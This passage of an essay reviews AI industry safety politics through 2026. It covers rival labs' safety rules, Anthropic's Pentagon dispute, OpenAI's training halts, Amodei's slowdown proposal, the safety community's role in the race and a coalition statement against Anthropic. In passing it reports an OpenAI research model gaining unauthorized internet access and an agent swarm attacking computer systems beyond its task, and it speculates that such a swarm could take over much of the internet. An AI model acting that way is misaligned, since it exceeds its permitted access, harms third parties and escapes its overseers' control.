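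OpenAI and Google DeepMind took their rivals into account in their safety rules before Anthropic did. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind had written that some protections were worth much less unless the whole industry adopted them. The three companies have different histories but made nearly the same exception, which suggests they faced a shared pressure.

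Anthropic's leaders kept warning about AI risk. In June 2026 the company both called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" and released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) compares such warnings with the company's dealings with investors. In 2023 Anthropic privately pitched an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and its 2026 share prospectus disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of its own code. That same year Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

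Chiang's comparison with ordinary technology companies also holds for how Anthropic got its data. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Idle Words warned in 2016 that people who think data will lead to AI will want as much of it as they can get.

### When caution cost something

There are several examples of costly restraint to set against Chiang's prediction, and some are better than others.

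Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most expensive. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and the label threatened much more business because it discourages defence contractors from using Claude. A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September an appeals court upheld the main one, two to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

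Few companies would accept this for the sake of two clauses in a contract. Still, these clauses were what remained of a broader policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost as soon as Anthropic's talks broke down, and said it included similar limits.

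OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It then cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The eleven-day halt was a modest sacrifice, since OpenAI had a stronger model in November. But Cegłowski and Chiang gave no reason to expect even this, and a company that cared only about winning would have fixed the security problem without stopping.

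September 2026 also brought the most prominent appeal for restraint from inside the industry. Early that month Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Within days its chief executive went much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" of improvement, and proposed three steps:

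1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

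Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies soon backed a slowdown.

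The first step is a concession, because evaluators working inside a company can embarrass it. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and the company's critics quickly used the estimate against it. The other two steps commit the company to nothing until others agree to them. Amodei presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is sensible if competition is the obstacle, but a leading company that wanted to keep its lead would propose the same thing, so we can't tell from the proposal alone which kind of company Anthropic is.

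Anthropic's record on legislation is similarly mixed. It withheld support from California's 2024 safety bill until legislators had removed some of the main provisions. Musk backed the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the narrower California bill that became law. The Future of Life Institute says that experts have since criticised a leaked draft of Anthropic's own federal bill for weakening states' powers.

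Chiang's prediction was partly right. The companies warned about the dangers of AI while racing to build it, as he would have expected, and they dropped several promises when keeping them became expensive. But Anthropic delayed a product in 2022 and gave up military business in 2026, which is hard to explain if its leaders were incapable of restraint.

### Did the community start the race?

Matthews worried early on that work on AI risk might hasten the disaster. That has become the most serious criticism of the community, and many of the people who now make it are members.

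Their case begins with money and introductions. Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both donors to Yudkowsky's institute, were early investors in DeepMind. OpenAI was founded out of fear of DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy then helped to fund it. At OpenAI, several of the most safety-minded researchers worked on making models larger. In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", co-written by four of Anthropic's future founders, showed how predictably a language model improves with more data, more computing power and a bigger network. The team then built GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

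The journalist Karen Hao describes how this happened in her 2025 book on OpenAI. Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that careful people would have a lead they could use to make the technology safe. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a large number for one model, but Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 in a new supercomputer. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and the rest of the industry followed after ChatGPT. Hao concludes that no other company, in Silicon Valley or China, would have spent so much on this approach without proof that it could pay.

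Defenders answer that the technology was coming anyway. Google researchers invented the Transformer, chips were getting cheaper, and someone would have noticed that larger models worked better. That is plausible, but it leaves open when the technology would have arrived without these laboratories. A delay of even two or three years could matter, and there is no way to measure it.

The harm from an earlier start depends on which years of safety research the world lost. Suppose the community brought powerful AI forward by two years. If safety research simply grows with time, the lost years are the last and most productive ones before such AI arrives, and at the 2026 rate researchers would have published about 2,000 safety papers in them at the three leading conferences. If researchers can do useful work only once they have capable models to study, most of that work happened earlier too, and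 the lost years are more like 2019, when those conferences accepted nine safety papers.

Amodei takes the second view. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of the time was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The growth of the field after ChatGPT gives him some support. But his argument covers only research. Legislatures and treaty negotiators also need time, and advances in models don't make them work faster. The argument is also convenient for Amodei, whose company spent those years building models.

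People who think the believers improved the outcome cite their work inside the laboratories. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Legg and Paul Christiano, taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better. The same technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later made language models much more likely to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. It also made the models good enough to sell, so the believers' critics can cite it too. Other contributions are easier to credit, such as Anthropic's work on what happens inside neural networks, the safety frameworks its rivals copied, and OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment and its list of incidents.

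Both readings can be right. The community probably brought powerful AI closer, and its members probably also made the leading laboratories more careful. Whether the added care outweighs the acceleration depends mainly on how dangerous AI turns out to be, which is what the two sides disagreed about from the start.

### Companies without the fear

Perhaps belief had little to do with this, and the laboratories acted as companies do in a race. If so, companies whose leaders never shared the fear should have behaved similarly.

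Mark Zuckerberg, the obvious comparison, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016 and said the danger seemed far-fetched, according to a journalist's message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. But in 2025 he created a superintelligence laboratory at Meta and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral, has compared talk of human-level AI to talk of creating God, and he also builds the most capable models he can afford. The safety grades and military policies below come from the Future of Life Institute.

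| Company | Its leader's view of the danger | Safety grade, summer 2026 | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei has warned of catastrophe for years | Passed | Once banned it, now seeks it with two limits |
| OpenAI | Altman in 2015: probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Passed | Once banned it, now seeks it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg in 2016: "hysterical" | Passed, in fourth place | Once banned it, now seeks it |
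| xAI | Musk has warned of catastrophe since 2014 | Failed, in seventh place | Seeks it |
| Mistral | Mensch dismisses the fear | Failed, in last place | Seeks it |

Everyone in the table raced, whatever they believed, so racing is very weak evidence that a worried founder was insincere. Fear also doesn't reliably predict caution. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other company head, but his company did worse than Zuckerberg's.

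The grades have their own bias. The institute exists to prevent catastrophe, so it rewards the kind of planning that people who fear catastrophe favour. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the method penalises companies that publish their models, because their customers add the safety controls. However, Musk was an early donor to the institute, and this clearly did not help his company's grade.

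Belief does vary inside the companies. By late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, including 533 at Anthropic and 62 at Meta, though Meta is many times larger than Anthropic. Anthropic also publishes more about risk than Meta does, but it doesn't try to move any more slowly.

Competition explains the conduct of the laboratories since about 2023 fairly well, but it doesn't explain well how the race began. In 2015 Google had no serious rival in the search for general AI, and Altman and Musk set out to create one because they feared what Google would do. A company that only wanted to make money had easier ways to do it. So Cegłowski's account fits the founding of the laboratories, and Chiang's fits their conduct once there were several of them.

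### A coalition against Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, call it the largest such sale ever. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. They urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

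That last phrase could have come from Cegłowski's talk, but many of the signers are among the people he was talking about. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, who once catalogued the causes of scepticism about AI risk. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, also signed. Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, funds Resolution. Other signers include Gary Marcus; Steven Pinker, who had explained the fear of AI as alpha-male psychology; and the philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of effective altruism. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that even Guillaume Verdon signed, although he founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

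Pinker could have signed the statement without changing his mind, because it attributes the warning about AI escaping control to Anthropic, which "warns" of it. A sceptic can accept every sentence and still think the warning is silly. The signers share a distrust of people who think their own power is good for everyone. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, describes the danger as a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

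The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but the word "quietly" is unfair to the February decision, which the company announced and the press covered widely. Several companies have worse safety grades, so the case against Anthropic rests on its claim to be different. The statement is therefore good evidence that the early complaint about power has spread to the AI risk community itself, but weaker evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals.

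### The backlash

Cegłowski also predicted that ordinary people would turn against the technology elite. He said in the Idle Words talk that "you can't tug on the levers of power indefinitely" before it starts to annoy people in a democracy.

Polls show that far more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it, and residents around the country have opposed new data centres. In March 2026 Christian groups, parents' organisations and trade unions, including the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. The November midterm elections favoured candidates who backed regulation, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, though the Center is hardly neutral.

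His explanation has held up less well. He expected people to resent being manipulated behind the scenes, but most seem more concerned about jobs, children and electricity bills. Some of the hostility also comes from what AI leaders say in public. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) blames Amodei's warnings for the public's negative view of AI and for some of the opposition to data centres.

Some of the people who fear AI have joined the backlash themselves. The Future of Life Institute lists the declaration among its own projects, and the groups behind it include PauseAI, which campaigns to stop development of more powerful models. Cegłowski imagined believers on one side and the public on the other, but by 2026 some believers were running the companies and others were helping teachers, actors and churches organise against those companies.
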